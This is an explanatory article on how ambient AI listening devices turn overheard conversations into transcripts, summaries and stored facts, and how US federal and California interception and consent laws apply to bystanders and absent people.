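# Bystander consent when ambient AI agents turn conversations into memories

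## What does an ambient AI agent keep from a conversation, and who is a bystander?

An ambient AI agent is software that listens to the speech around it without being addressed, and stores or acts on what it hears. It follows the whole conversation, whereas an older voice assistant waits for a wake word, carries out a command and waits again. In 2026 ambient agents run in meeting software, phone apps, pendants, wristbands, watches and glasses. Their makers sell them mostly as memory aids that transcribe and summarize conversations, pick out the promises people made and bring them up again later.

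The wearer is the person who owns the device or app and switches it on, even if nobody wears it. A bystander is anyone whose speech the device or app picks up without their agreement, which can include the people talking with the wearer and strangers nearby in a public place.

### Six products of one coffee

Ana sits in a café wearing a listening device. Her friend Ben has agreed to it. Carla joins them, and nobody asks for her consent. A barista serves them, and two strangers at the next table talk about their own affairs. The friends also talk about Dev, who isn't there. By the time they leave, the agent has produced six things.

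| Product | What it holds | Whose words or affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Audio buffer | The last 15 seconds of sound | Everyone the microphone can reach |
| Transcript | The talk, written out | Everyone whose speech the software could make out |
| Summary | A few lines on what people discussed | Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev; perhaps the barista and the strangers |
| Task | "Send Carla the lease by Friday" | Ana and Carla |
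| Stored fact | "Dev has started chemotherapy" | Dev |
| Log entry | Time, place, duration, number of voices | All six speakers, none by name |

The buffer is audio, and the other five are derived artifacts, which the software makes from captured speech. These can last years longer than the audio.

Carla and the barista are unasked participants because they take part in the wearer's conversation but nobody asked for their agreement. The strangers are persons within earshot. Ana could ask Carla in five seconds, but to ask the strangers she would have to interrupt people who have no business with her. Carla also knows that Ana can hear her, so she can choose her words with Ana in mind, if not Ana's device, while the strangers have chosen theirs for each other.

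Dev is an absent person, not a bystander, because the microphone never picks up Dev's voice. Yet the most sensitive item in the table is about Dev. Even if Ana had gotten consent from everyone in the café, she would not have had Dev's. A safeguard that recognizes voices and drops them would have no recording of Dev to drop. Friends have always talked about absent friends, and Ana would have known about the chemotherapy anyway. But Ana forgets things and has some sense of when to keep quiet, whereas a stored fact stays searchable, and software determines whether it comes up at the wrong moment.

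Something close to this scene has already happened. In *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, the reporter Joseph Cox (2026) describes wearing an Apple Watch with a pre-release listening feature into a café. The summary that arrived ten minutes later included the barista's trick for getting a video game cheaply. It also covered the barista's chat with other customers, which Cox had been too busy typing to follow: holiday plans, what some friends did while drunk, and the city where somebody's girlfriend's family lived. That girlfriend is in Dev's position. One reporter's trial doesn't show how often this happens, but it makes the café example hard to dismiss as contrived.

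### From microphone to memory

Makers arrange the steps differently and describe them in varying detail. A research project at MIT offers an unusually full account. For *Before You Say It*, Samaradivakara, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 14 people wear an always-on smartwatch for seven to ten days. They collected more than 1,000 hours of speech to test whether a language model could predict how a wearer would respond in conversation.

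The microphone first converts all sound in range into a stream of numbers, including Ana's voice, the strangers' voices and the noise of the espresso machine. A small speech detection program then checks continuously whether the stream contains speech, but not who is speaking. On the MIT watch, this program ran on the device itself, and when it detected speech, the watch sent clips of two to three minutes to a server.

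Some devices also keep a rolling buffer, a short stretch of memory that they constantly overwrite so that it holds only the last few seconds of sound. In the café, the buffer fills whether or not Ana does anything. Unless she presses the button, the sound is erased within 15 seconds without anyone hearing it. If she does press it, the device transcribes words that people spoke before she decided to.

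Speech recognition produces the transcript, the first product that a person can read, search or forward. Makers tend to delete the audio at this point. The MIT team deleted its recordings immediately after processing, and Amazon (2026) says it processes audio from Bee, its line of wearable listening devices, in real time and then deletes it. Who else can see the transcript depends on where the software runs. The pendant Omi passes conversations through ChatGPT, according to Forristal's (2026) TechCrunch roundup, *The hottest AI wearables and gadgets you should know about*, so a second company handles what Carla said.

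Noise limits transcription, though Cox's café was evidently quiet enough. In *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to transcribe recordings of six people's daily lives but gave up because the speech was too sparse and the surroundings too loud for coherent transcripts.

Diarization then divides the transcript by speaker, using labels such as "Speaker A" and "Speaker B" instead of names. This step produces the count of voices in Ana's log entry. The MIT team added speaker verification, which tests whether a stretch of speech comes from one enrolled person. Each wearer supplied a 20-second voice sample, and the software labeled every utterance either "User" or "Other". Of 15,066 utterances, 43% were labeled "Other", and these stayed in the transcript. Another program replaced names with placeholders, which helps, but anyone who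 knows Ana's friends could probably still work out which of them has started chemotherapy.

The study required wearers to tell people about the recording and get their agreement before each interaction. Afterwards, the wearers reviewed their own transcripts on a website and removed what they did not want to share, which was 0.16% on average. They also decided what was shared from the "Other" speakers.

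Next, a language model condenses the transcript into a summary, which loses the exact wording and often the record of who said what. The summary can also contain mistakes. *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a reviewer whose watch summarized TikTok videos as if they were events in the reviewer's life. Ana can read the summary on her phone. Amazon promises that no one else, including its own staff, can open Bee's transcripts and summaries unless the customer chooses to share them. The promise is strong, but Amazon makes it to Ana, its customer, and not to Carla.

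Extraction picks out the items worth keeping separately, here the lease and the chemotherapy. Bee can then draft an email or create a calendar invitation from something the wearer mentioned. In *Overhearing LLM Agents*, a survey of systems that listen in on human conversation, Zhu and Callison-Burch (2025) separate read-only tasks, such as looking up a calendar, from read-write tasks, which change something that later tasks depend on. Sending Carla the lease is a read-write task. They also describe background tasks, in which an agent updates its own picture of the world and shows the user nothing. If extraction works that way, Ana may not learn that her agent has a note on Dev's health until the note turns up somewhere.

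The artifacts then go into long-term memory, and designers have to decide how much of the original to keep. Zheng and colleagues compared several designs on simulated conversations, asking questions that a system could answer only from what it had stored. Over a simulated year, with the better of two language models, a system that kept the transcript answered 46% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with 40% for one that kept summaries and 20% for one that kept only short extracted facts. With the other model, the figures were 38%, 26% and 11%. Both models are old and the dialogues were synthetic, so the exact gaps may not carry over to current products. Still, the ordering suggests why a company might readily give up audio but be much slower to give up the words, since the design that keeps the least of what Carla said also serves Ana worst.

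Retrieval is the last stage, and it has no time limit. Amazon says Bee finds patterns across months of conversations, emails, calendar entries and health data, including shifts in the customer's relationships. Ana might ask what she owes people this week, and the agent might mention the lease. If she has it draft a group invitation, it might suggest a date that avoids Dev's treatment.

### When the listening starts

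Zhu and Callison-Burch took the phrase "overhearing agents" from early 2000s research on computer programs that monitored messages between other programs. They classify modern overhearing agents by what activates them. An always-active agent monitors every conversation while it is on and offers help when it judges help useful. A user-initiated agent waits for a request, such as a button press on a smartwatch. Post-hoc analysis happens after the conversation ends, as when a note-taking service sends out a meeting summary. A rule-based agent starts in response to a place, a calendar entry or an open application.

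These differences matter to the wearer. In an experiment that the survey cites, user-initiated agents activated one-fifth as often as always-active ones, which means far fewer unwanted suggestions. The categories are less reassuring for a bystander, because they describe when the agent acts for its user, and the microphone may be on at other times. An agent with a rolling buffer takes in sound even before its user presses the button to start it. The survey classifies Bee as post-hoc analysis because its summaries and to-dos arrive at the end of the day, but Bee builds them from transcripts it collects throughout the day. Carla would need to know when the microphone is open and what is kept after it closes, and she can't learn either from the label "after the fact."

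### The products of 2026

Some meeting assistants join a video call as a listed participant and afterwards produce notes and action items. People on the call can see the assistant, so they have a chance to object or leave, but staying on a call they need to attend is weak evidence of agreement. Tech Brew's *The always-on-the-record era* describes people who add a refusal of consent to their Zoom display names, which probably influences the host more than the software.

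Other assistants capture audio from the user's own computer. Granola, the best-known example, captures sound from the machine's microphone and speakers, so no extra attendee appears and the others on the call see nothing unusual. It can also be used outside calls. Cox reports that tech workers around San Francisco use apps of this sort at work, in bars and on dates.

Pendants and wristbands bring the same function into public places. Amazon's current models are the Bee Frontier, a wristband that also clips to clothing, and the Bee Eclipse, a card that attaches to the back of a phone; they cost $74.99 and $99.99, according to CBS News' *Amazon launches new "personal AI" devices that can listen to your conversations*. The Bee wearable starts and stops recording with one press of a button and shows a green light while recording. Jeff Williams, a former security engineer at Amazon's cloud division,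 objects that the light and the consent prompt reach the wearer and not the people being recorded. *Amazon's new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon responded by pointing to automatic shutoff and to reminders that users should ask permission. According to BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare*, the shutoff comes after 15 minutes of silence, which may not occur all day in a busy café. Meta has been more cautious with the Muse Charm, a $299 pocket device that went on sale in December 2026. Meta advertises note-taking and an agent that the user reaches with one press, and *Meta launches $299 Muse Charm AI pendant as Zuckerberg expands wearables push* (Sunil, 2026) reports the company's assurance that the microphone will not always be on and that the device will not start recording by itself.

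Smart glasses put microphones, and usually a camera, into an object that people no longer notice. Zheng and colleagues, several of whom work for the glasses maker RayNeo, list Ray-Ban Meta, RayNeo's own models and Xiaomi's AI glasses among devices that could keep a microphone on all the time. The glasses appeal to wearers because they can display help in view, such as a live translation of what the other person is saying. With a camera running, they may also link Carla's words to her face. Zheng and colleagues call for visible recording indicators and a way for bystanders to opt out.

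### Whose yes counts

Zhu and Callison-Burch find that existing systems either record only if everyone agrees or record by default, on the assumption that people who object will stay away. US states divide in roughly the same way.

Under one-party consent, a recording is lawful if one participant agrees to it. Most states, including New York, follow this rule, so Ana's own consent is enough for a conversation she takes part in.

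Under all-party consent, every participant must agree. According to Tech Brew, 11 states require this, including California, where Ana would need Carla's consent as well as Ben's.

Neither rule requires Dev's consent, because Dev was not a participant. Ana takes no part in the strangers' conversation, so her consent does not count even in a one-party state, and her device is picking up their talk without any participant's consent.

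## When does listening with a device count as interception?

Ana's use of her device is not unlawful merely because nobody at the next table agreed to it. The federal Wiretap Act, which Congress passed in 1968 and updated in 1986, forbids interception, which means intentionally using a device to acquire the contents of a communication. When the communication is speech in a room, the speakers must also have had good reason to think that nobody was intercepting it. If any of these elements is missing, the Act does not require consent.

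### Intention, acquisition and a device

The main prohibition, the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), covers anyone who "intentionally intercepts" a wire, oral or electronic communication. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. Face-to-face speech is an oral communication, and the Act adds a second offense for intercepting oral communications with a device, if the person uses it on the premises of a business or knows it came through the mail or interstate commerce. Either condition would be enough here, since a café is a business and Ana's device probably came by mail.

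Before 1986 the Act said "willfully" where it now says "intentionally". In December 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, took "intentionally" to mean with a conscious objective, according to Casemine's commentary *Veksler v. Wipro, LLC*. The case was a freelancer's suit over security software on a personal laptop, and the court decided it by summary order, which does not bind later panels. Still, this reading may be Ana's best defense against claims by the strangers. She wants to remember her coffee with Ben and Carla, and the software happened to understand the strangers talking in the background. The defense gets weaker if she wears the device to find out what goes on around her. It probably also gets weaker if she has read a month of summaries full of other people's conversations and leaves the microphone on, although her lawyer could reply that knowing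 about a side effect isn't the same as wanting it.

Acquisition is easier to establish. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section defines interception as the "aural or other acquisition of the contents" of a communication through a device. The Justice Department's *Definition—"Intercept"* limits this to acquisition during the communication, and a live microphone meets even that narrower definition. Whether a summary counts as contents is a separate question.

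Almost anything that can capture speech counts as a device. The Act excludes hearing aids and telephone equipment that a business uses in the ordinary course of its work. Covington's *Use of AI Call Center Without Consent Not a Federal Wiretap Violation* (2026) describes a suit by a dental patient whose calls went through an AI analysis service without her consent. In January 2026 a federal court in Illinois held that the telephone exclusion covered the service. Ana could not easily rely on that exclusion, even if her agent runs on a phone, because she isn't conducting business when she has coffee with friends.

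### What people in a café can expect

The remaining element comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth and recorded a man passing betting information to Miami and Boston. The government argued that he had no claim because the agents never entered the booth, which was partly glass. The Court answered that he had shut the door to keep out "the uninvited ear", and that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places." Courts still use the test from Justice Harlan's concurrence, which requires that the person has shown an actual expectation of privacy and that society is prepared to recognize that expectation as reasonable.

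Congress passed the Wiretap Act six months later and included the same idea in its definition of an oral communication. The speaker must be "exhibiting an expectation that such communication is not subject to interception", and the circumstances must justify that expectation. This requirement applies only to oral communications. A voice on a video call travels by wire, and the Act protects it whatever the speaker expected, so taking the call in a crowded room does not weaken the protection against interception by a meeting assistant.

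For speech in person, the place matters. According to the Justice Department's *Definitions—"Oral Communication"*, the 1968 Senate report treated an expectation of privacy as normally justified in a home or an office, but not in a jail cell or an open field. A café falls in between. Harlan wrote that "conversations in the open" would have no protection against being overheard, which seems to weigh against protecting strangers there, but the Court also said that a person can keep something private in a place open to the public.

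The Fifth Circuit's *Kee v. City of Rowlett* (2001) is the most useful guide to such places. Police had hidden a microphone in a funeral urn at the graves of two murdered children, and it recorded for about fourteen hours during a memorial service. The children's father and grandmother sued. The court listed six considerations:

- how loudly people spoke
- how near others were
- whether someone present might report the conversation
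- what the speakers did to keep it private
- whether a listener needed technology to hear it
- the place itself

The family lost, mainly because it gave the court no evidence about who stood nearby, how loudly anyone spoke or what anyone had done to keep the service private. The press had also attended.

The opinion includes an example close to the café. Two judges talking in hushed voices on the courthouse steps may have a reasonable expectation of privacy (REP), but they might lose it by speaking loudly or by standing among people who could eavesdrop. The blog post *N.D.Cal.: Conversations outside courthouse were entitled to REP* reports that a federal court in northern California later protected conversations outside a courthouse, in a case where the parties had relied on the *Kee* list.

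The strangers' case depends on details that no device directly records. They have a fair claim if they leaned together and kept their voices down, but probably not if Ana could have followed every word from her chair, because courts have long let people record what they could hear with the unaided ear.

That rule fits an ambient agent badly. In the unaided-ear cases, a person was usually there to listen, but at Ana's table the software transcribed strangers nobody was paying attention to. The Act also refers to speakers' expectations about interception, and someone who expects a neighbor to overhear a conversation and forget it by evening may not expect a transcript. The Fifth Circuit noticed this difference in *Kee* and called the use of technology the family's strongest argument, but it still required proof of what the speakers had done to protect themselves. The test is also circular,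 and this problem will get worse. As more people wear listening devices in cafés, it becomes less reasonable to expect that no one is wearing one, so the protection could shrink without any change in the statute.

### One party's consent

Even if every element is present, the Act permits a private person to intercept a communication if that person "is a party to the communication" or if one of the parties has given prior consent. This is the federal version of one-party consent, and it covers Ana's talk with Carla and the barista. Ben's agreement is a separate ground for recording his conversations. If Ana goes to the restroom and leaves the device on the table, she is no longer a party to what Ben and Carla say, but the recording remains lawful because Ben has consented. Without his consent, it would not be covered.

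The rule is based on the idea that anyone who talks to Ana risks having her repeat what they say. The Supreme Court has described the risk of betrayal by a listener as "probably inherent in the conditions of human society", a line that the Fifth Circuit quoted in *Kee*. On this view, Carla took that risk when she chose to speak to Ana, and a recording only repeats her words more accurately.

The strangers took no such chance on Ana, because her consent covers only the conversations she takes part in, and there are several in the café. If one of the strangers turns round to ask her whether the cake is any good, Ana may record that exchange, but not the talk before and after it. The barista is in Carla's position when taking Ana's order and in the strangers' position when chatting with the next customer. Congress addressed this situation in its 1968 findings, which state that interception without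 any party's consent should happen only when a court has authorized it.

vLex's *This Week At The Ninth* describes a custody dispute in which Sean Abid put a recording device in his child's backpack and, while he was elsewhere, captured conversations between the child and Abid's former wife, Lyudmyla Pyankovska. He gave edited transcripts to his lawyer for the custody case and later posted them on Facebook. According to the summary of the Ninth Circuit's *Pyankovska v. Abid* (2023), the trial court entered a default judgment against Abid and awarded Pyankovska $10,000 under the federal Act, and the appeals court then vacated the judgment. The lawyer argued that a parent can consent on a child's behalf. JD Supra's *This Week at the Ninth* reports that the court rejected this because the conversations took place in the mother's home and car when Abid did not have custody. Ana's intention is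 much more open to dispute than Abid's, because he wanted those conversations and she does not want the strangers'. But her position on consent is no stronger than his was.

The Act's definition of an "aggrieved person" includes both a party and "a person against whom the interception was directed". That might include Dev, the absent friend, if Ana had switched on the device to gather news about Dev's health. But the Act uses the term for people who may ask a court to exclude evidence, so qualifying would not affect a fact stored on Ana's phone.

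### Recording for a criminal or tortious purpose

One-party consent fails if the person intercepts the communication "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". A tort is a civil wrong, such as fraud or defamation. If Ana recorded Carla in order to blackmail her, neither Ana's consent nor Ben's would make the recording lawful.

The exception is harder to apply when the recording itself might be the wrong. Secretly recording someone can amount to intrusion, a privacy tort, and if that were enough, the exception would apply to a great many secret recordings and leave little of the one-party rule. Appeals courts have mostly refused to go that far. In *Planned Parenthood Federation v. Center for Medical Progress* (2022), the Ninth Circuit reversed a jury's Wiretap Act verdict against activists who had secretly recorded Planned Parenthood staff. It applied the same principle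 to a telephone call in *Weston v. Lefiti* (2024), requiring the plaintiff to describe a crime or tort independent of the act of recording. The Second Circuit held in *Caro v. Weintraub* (2010) that the unlawful intention must exist when the recording is made. Under that rule, Ana would not lose her protection by deciding a month later to do something harmful with the transcript, although the later act might itself be unlawful.

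The disagreement now comes from suits over tracking software on websites, especially hospital websites. The plaintiffs say that a hospital sent their health information to an advertising company. The hospital replies that it was a party to the communication and wanted to sell its services, not to break the law. WilmerHale's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) found that a few courts require specific intent to commit a crime or tort, which an advertising motive does not satisfy, and that many others dismissed claims because the defendant had to intend the interception to further a separate, later wrong. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, had said in older cases that the recorder must intend to break the law or commit a tort, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Tracking Pixel Lawsuit Wave Hits Illinois* (2026). In 2025, one trial-level decision dismissed a complaint against Chestnut Health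 Systems that merely asserted a bad purpose, but another, *Stein v. Edward-Elmhurst Health*, held that a disclosure in violation of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, can satisfy the exception.

Some trial courts have gone further in plaintiffs' favor. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Courts Expand ECPA Wiretapping Liability Through Crime-Tort Exception* describes suits against the advertising companies PubMatic and OpenX in which the same California federal judge let an alleged invasion of privacy override consent. Another California ruling, *Lakes v. Ubisoft*, distinguished the purpose of an interception from its effect.

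Two appeals courts have taken up the question. The First Circuit heard *Goulart v. Cape Cod Healthcare* in April 2026, after a trial judge ruled that the exception does not cover data collected for commercial purposes. Bloomberg Law's *‘Purpose’ Targeted by First Circuit in Wiretapping Oral Argument* (2026) reports that the panel questioned the hospital's lawyer skeptically. In *Stein*, which went to the Seventh Circuit, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, filed a brief in August supporting the patients. EPIC (2026) announced it as a defense of private health communications.

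The stakes are lower for Ana than for a hospital. HIPAA binds health providers and their contractors, so her note about Dev's chemotherapy does not violate it. A wearer who records in order to remember does not intend a separate wrong, and would probably keep the protection of the one-party rule under all but the broadest reading of the exception. Ana's innocent purpose does not help her with the strangers, however, because the exception only removes a consent defense, which she never had with them.

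### California's rule for confidential communications

The federal Act sets a minimum, and states can demand more. California Penal Code *Section 632* (2024) makes it a crime to intentionally use an electronic device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication "without the consent of all parties". It covers face-to-face and telephone conversations, and injured parties can also sue.

The most important word is "confidential". A communication is confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that any party wants it confined to the parties, unless it takes place at a public gathering or wherever the parties "may reasonably expect that the communication may be overheard or recorded."

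California's lower courts disagreed for years about whether the state's protection for confidential conversations covered the secrecy of the information or only the privacy of the conversation. The California Supreme Court settled the question in *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002). Honorine Flanagan had installed a voice-activated recorder that taped her husband's telephone calls with his son Michael. Many of the calls were trivial, such as asking for directions or confirming the time of a meeting. A jury found 24 of them confidential. The Court of Appeal accepted only two, because Michael could not prove what was said in the others and so could not show that he had expected the content to stay secret. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that a conversation is confidential if a party has an objectively reasonable expectation that nobody is overhearing or recording it, regardless of its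 subject or who may hear about it later.

The court also rejected the reasoning behind one-party consent. It relied on an earlier case that distinguished repeating a conversation secondhand from immediately transmitting it to "an unannounced second auditor", which could be a person or a machine. Under that reasoning, Carla accepts that Ana may gossip about the lease, but not that Ana's device may listen to the conversation.

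That would be enough for Carla if they were sitting in Ana's kitchen. In a café, she also has to get past the exclusion for conversations that the parties may expect others to overhear. The closest precedent, the California Court of Appeal's *Wilkins v. National Broadcasting Co* (1999), went against the people recorded. Television producers posing as investors took two salesmen to lunch in Malibu and filmed them with hidden cameras. They sat on a crowded patio, and one salesman neither paused nor lowered his voice when waiters came by. The court held that the conversation was not confidential.

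*Wilkins* relied partly on the test that *Flanagan* later rejected. The *Wilkins* court gave weight to the fact that the salesmen would have told anyone the same things, and a court today should give that less weight. The presence of waiters and people at neighboring tables would still count, and would probably be enough to defeat a claim over a loud sales pitch. But a court could reasonably decide either way if the conversation were a quiet one about a friend's cancer that stopped when the barista came over.

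California also has the separate tort of intrusion, which treats overhearing differently. In the California Supreme Court case *Sanders v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999), a reporter took a job undercover and secretly recorded colleagues in an open office. *Reporter's hidden camera in open office space can violate privacy* (1999), from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, explains that the court let an employee's claim proceed even though coworkers could hear the conversation. A person can expect to be overheard by some people and still object to a hidden recorder. However, the intrusion must be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and a friend's use of a memory aid often won't meet that standard.

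Calls that involve a cell phone or cordless phone get stronger protection. A separate section, 632.7, requires all parties to consent to the recording of these calls, whether or not they are confidential, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Reporter's Recording Guide* (2021). If Carla had called Ana's cell phone about the lease instead of joining the table, Ana would have needed Carla's consent to record the call, even in a noisy café.

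### The other all-party states

Published counts of all-party consent states differ. Tech Brew reported 11, while Jodka's *When the Microphone Lives on Your Face*, a 2026 lawyers' guide to smart glasses, lists 13: California, Connecticut, Delaware, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, Montana, New Hampshire, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Washington.

This list of all-party-consent states is partly misleading for a conversation in a café. Connecticut requires everyone's consent for telephone and electronic communications but only one party's consent in person. Oregon requires all-party consent in person but only one-party consent for electronic communications. Courts have narrowed Michigan's statute. Nevada is not on the list, but courts have read its law to require all-party consent for telephone calls. Jodka advises lawyers to look up the particular statute rather than rely on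 the count of thirteen.

Illinois law also depends on secrecy. In May 2026 a federal judge sent to trial claims that the Vrdolyak Law Group had recorded employees' conversations and calls. According to Bloomberg Law's *Wiretap Lawsuit Against Vrdolyak Law Group Advances to Trial* (2026), the judge found that a jury could conclude the firm had recorded the calls surreptitiously, as the Illinois statute uses the word.

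Visibility also matters in other states because consent can be implied. Jodka explains that someone who knows about a recording and keeps talking has generally agreed to it, but that smart glasses remove the visible cue this argument depends on. A green light on Ana's wristband supports implied consent only if Carla sees it and knows what it means.

### Hearing aids and memory aids

The federal definition of a device excludes "a hearing aid or similar device" used "to correct subnormal hearing to not better than normal". California has a similar exclusion for people with impaired hearing who use such devices to hear "sounds ordinarily audible to the human ear." Without these exclusions, a person with a hearing aid could be breaking the law by sitting near a conversation on a bus.

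Both exclusions concern hearing. Makers sell ambient agents as memory aids, which help a forgetful wearer recall a promise to send a lease as well as a person with normal memory would. But if Ana hears normally, her device corrects no hearing loss and the exclusion is not available, however poor her memory is.

Suppose instead that Ana has hearing loss and wears glasses that caption speech. The captions have a good claim to be a "similar device", since they let her read what others hear. But if the microphones pick up the strangers' whispers, which nobody with ordinary hearing could follow from Ana's chair, the glasses correct her hearing to better than normal, which the federal exclusion doesn't cover. Storing the captions as a searchable transcript also goes beyond what ordinary hearing does. Because the exclusion depends on how the wearer is using the device, the same glasses could fall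 within it while they display Carla's words and outside it when they store them. To rely on the exclusion, a maker would have to offer captions that disappear and limit the microphones to the range of normal hearing.

Jodka notes that smart glasses can give prompts and reminders to people with cognitive or memory disabilities, and that the Americans with Disabilities Act may oblige employers and businesses to allow the glasses. The Act could stop the café from turning Ana away, but it wouldn't count as Carla's consent. In states that require everyone's consent, Jodka still recommends that employers tell the others in a meeting that someone is using an assistive device, without naming the disability.

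### The café, person by person

The table assumes that Ana hears normally and records only to help her memory, and that the café is busy but not so loud that people have to shout.

| Person | Federal law | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | A party to the talk at her own table, so her consent is enough there | Needs everyone's consent if the conversation is confidential |
| Ben | Has agreed, which also covers his talk with Carla while Ana is away | Has agreed, but only for himself |
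| Carla | Ana does not have to ask her | Ana must ask if Carla could reasonably expect that nobody would overhear or record; doubtful at a crowded table, stronger if they speak quietly |
| Barista | Like Carla when serving Ana, like the strangers when talking to other customers | Talk at a busy counter is probably not confidential |
| Strangers | Nobody has consented; unlawful if they spoke quietly enough to expect no interception and Ana intentionally picked them up | Nobody has consented; unlawful if their talk was confidential and Ana recorded it intentionally |
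| Dev | Took part in no conversation, so there is nothing of Dev's to intercept | Not a party, so Dev's consent is not required |

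## Do transcripts, summaries and extracted tasks fall under interception laws?

Transcripts, summaries and extracted tasks can fall under interception laws even after the software has deleted the audio. Suppose the two strangers spoke quietly and Ana wanted to hear them, so her device intercepted their conversation unlawfully. By evening the audio is gone, but Ana still has a transcript, a summary and perhaps a stored fact or two. The federal Wiretap Act forbids the capture itself. It also forbids people to disclose or use the contents of a conversation when they know those contents came from an unlawful interception, and it defines contents broadly enough to include a summary.

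### Capture, contents and later use

Capturing a conversation is an offense whatever the person does with the result, and the U.S. Code also punishes anyone who "endeavors to intercept" one. If Ana's device acquires the strangers' words at 10:15, deleting the audio at 10:16 does not undo the offense. Keeping only a summary does not help her either, because the device had to acquire their words to summarize them.

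The definition of contents removes most of the doubt about that last step. Under the U.S. Code, the term "includes any information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. Purport means the gist of what somebody says, and a summary consists of little else. The definition does not require exact words or a sound file. The Act also defines interception as acquiring contents and does not mention recording, which is awkward for a company like Apple, which says its watch records nothing.

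Disclosure and use are separate offenses with the same five-year maximum. They apply to anyone, including people who never touched the device, who intentionally discloses or uses contents "knowing or having reason to know" that the information came from an unlawful interception. If Ana texts Ben a summary of the strangers' plan to bid on an apartment, she has disclosed contents. If Ben knows how she got it and bids first, he has used them.

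Both offenses depend on an earlier violation. Federal law allows Ana to capture her conversation with Carla because Ana herself consents, so the Wiretap Act does not stop her from sending a summary of it to anyone. Carla might still have a claim under another law, for instance if Ana publicized something private about her.

### A later summary is not a second interception

If summarizing counted as interception, Ana would need a legal basis every time her agent reread an old transcript. The Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Turk* (1976) is the main authority against that idea. Police in Dade County, Florida, stopped a car after a drug tip, took a cassette from it and played it without a warrant. They heard a telephone call between Charles Kabbaby, one of the men they had arrested, and Frederick Turk. A jury later convicted Turk of perjury for denying to a grand jury that he had dealt in marijuana.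 Turk argued that the police had intercepted his call by playing the tape.

The court disagreed. Kabbaby had intercepted the call when he recorded it, which was lawful because he was a party, and the officers only listened afterwards. The court thought "acquisition" through a device referred to what happens while people are talking, and it worried that a single recording could otherwise lead to "innumerable" interceptions. It also noted that Congress had separately banned disclosure, a ban that would be largely redundant if receiving the contents from the original interceptor were itself an interception. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual* adopts the same reading.

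So if Ana lawfully records a conversation with Ben in March and asks for a summary in June, she does not intercept anything in June. The same is true if a newer model rereads two years of her transcripts and extracts every promise. Carla might reasonably mind this rereading more than the original recording, since it can reveal things nobody noticed at the time, but the federal Act treats it as reading.

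This rule does not exempt an agent that works while people talk. In *United States v. Szymuszkiewicz* (2010), a tax officer had set his supervisor's email program to forward her messages to him. He argued that each message had already arrived when the copy went out. The Seventh Circuit upheld his conviction because the copying took place within about a second of arrival. A microphone in a café captures speech with even less delay. The MIT watch uploaded speech in clips, but it had already acquired the speech before the upload delay.

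The court in *Turk* said that an "aural acquisition" might be complete only once the people responsible for the device had heard the recording. On that view, an ambient agent might never complete an interception if no human hears its audio. But the court was interpreting the 1968 text. In 1986 Congress changed "aural acquisition" to "aural or other acquisition", which makes it hard to argue that someone must listen.

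### The dictation machine at Iroquois Memorial Hospital

In the Seventh Circuit case *McCann v. Iroquois Memorial Hospital* (2010), a machine captured a private conversation, and people used a typed transcript of it against the speakers.

On February 24, 2006, Valerie McCann went to the radiologist Leslie Lindberg's office to have him sign some checks. She had just lost her job at the hospital. Lindberg had been dictating a report and says he turned the machine off when she came in. The tape has his last sentence of dictation, then a click, then McCann in the middle of a sentence about the checks. They went on to criticize the trustees and the chief executive, Stephen Leurck. McCann described what she saw as Leurck's "pecking order", a sort of hit list with Lindberg at the top.

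The recording went to a transcriptionist along with Lindberg's medical reports. The transcriptionist assumed Lindberg had forgotten to switch off the machine and emailed Susan Freed, who oversaw the transcription staff. Freed listened to the conversation, advised the transcriptionist to type it up, and contacted Leurck. He read the transcript, played the recording, told the trustees about it, and gave one of them a copy. He also wrote to the chairman that the pair needed "to be put in their respective places". Soon afterwards the hospital terminated Lindberg's privileges, and he kept them only because of a state court order. Leurck banned McCann from the building except for health care.

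McCann and Lindberg sued, alleging that Freed had walked in during the conversation, picked up some forms beside the machine and secretly turned it on. Freed remembered walking in on them, but on a different day. The trial judge ruled for all the defendants without a trial.

The appeals court vacated that ruling for Freed and the hospital. Three people could have started the machine, and all three denied it. The recording began mid-conversation, which is hard to explain if Lindberg had left the machine running. Freed had complained about Lindberg's dictation habits, which gave her a reason to discredit him. The court called the dispute a "swearing contest", which a judge should not settle without a trial. Freed admitted passing on the recording and the transcript, so the court also sent back the disclosure claim against her. The hospital stayed in the case as her employer, a point it had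 not contested on appeal.

Leurck and the trustees won because of what they knew. People who disclose or use contents are liable only if they know, or have reason to know, enough facts to work out that the interception was illegal, including that no exception covered it. Freed had told Leurck that Lindberg left the machine on by accident. If Leurck knew nothing more, he had no reason to suspect a violation, because the Act "does not cover inadvertent interceptions". A letter from the plaintiffs' lawyer did not change that, because it accused Leurck himself of the interception, which he knew was false, and offered no facts about anyone else. He later asked two trustees to return any copies, and the court refused to treat this as a sign of guilt, since a careful executive would do the same. McCann testified that one trustee had told her the recording was illegal, but she and Lindberg had conceded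 that this trustee never used or disclosed the transcript.

No party argued that a typed transcript fell outside the Act, and the court treated it the same way as the tape. That treatment is persuasive, but it is not a ruling on the question because the court heard no argument about it.

The knowledge rule will protect most people who receive an ambient agent's output. When Ben gets a summary by email with no information about who agreed to the listening, he knows even less than Leurck did. The rule also gives makers a poor incentive, because labeling each summary with the names of the people who had consented would give recipients the facts that could make them liable.

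### When the capture was an accident

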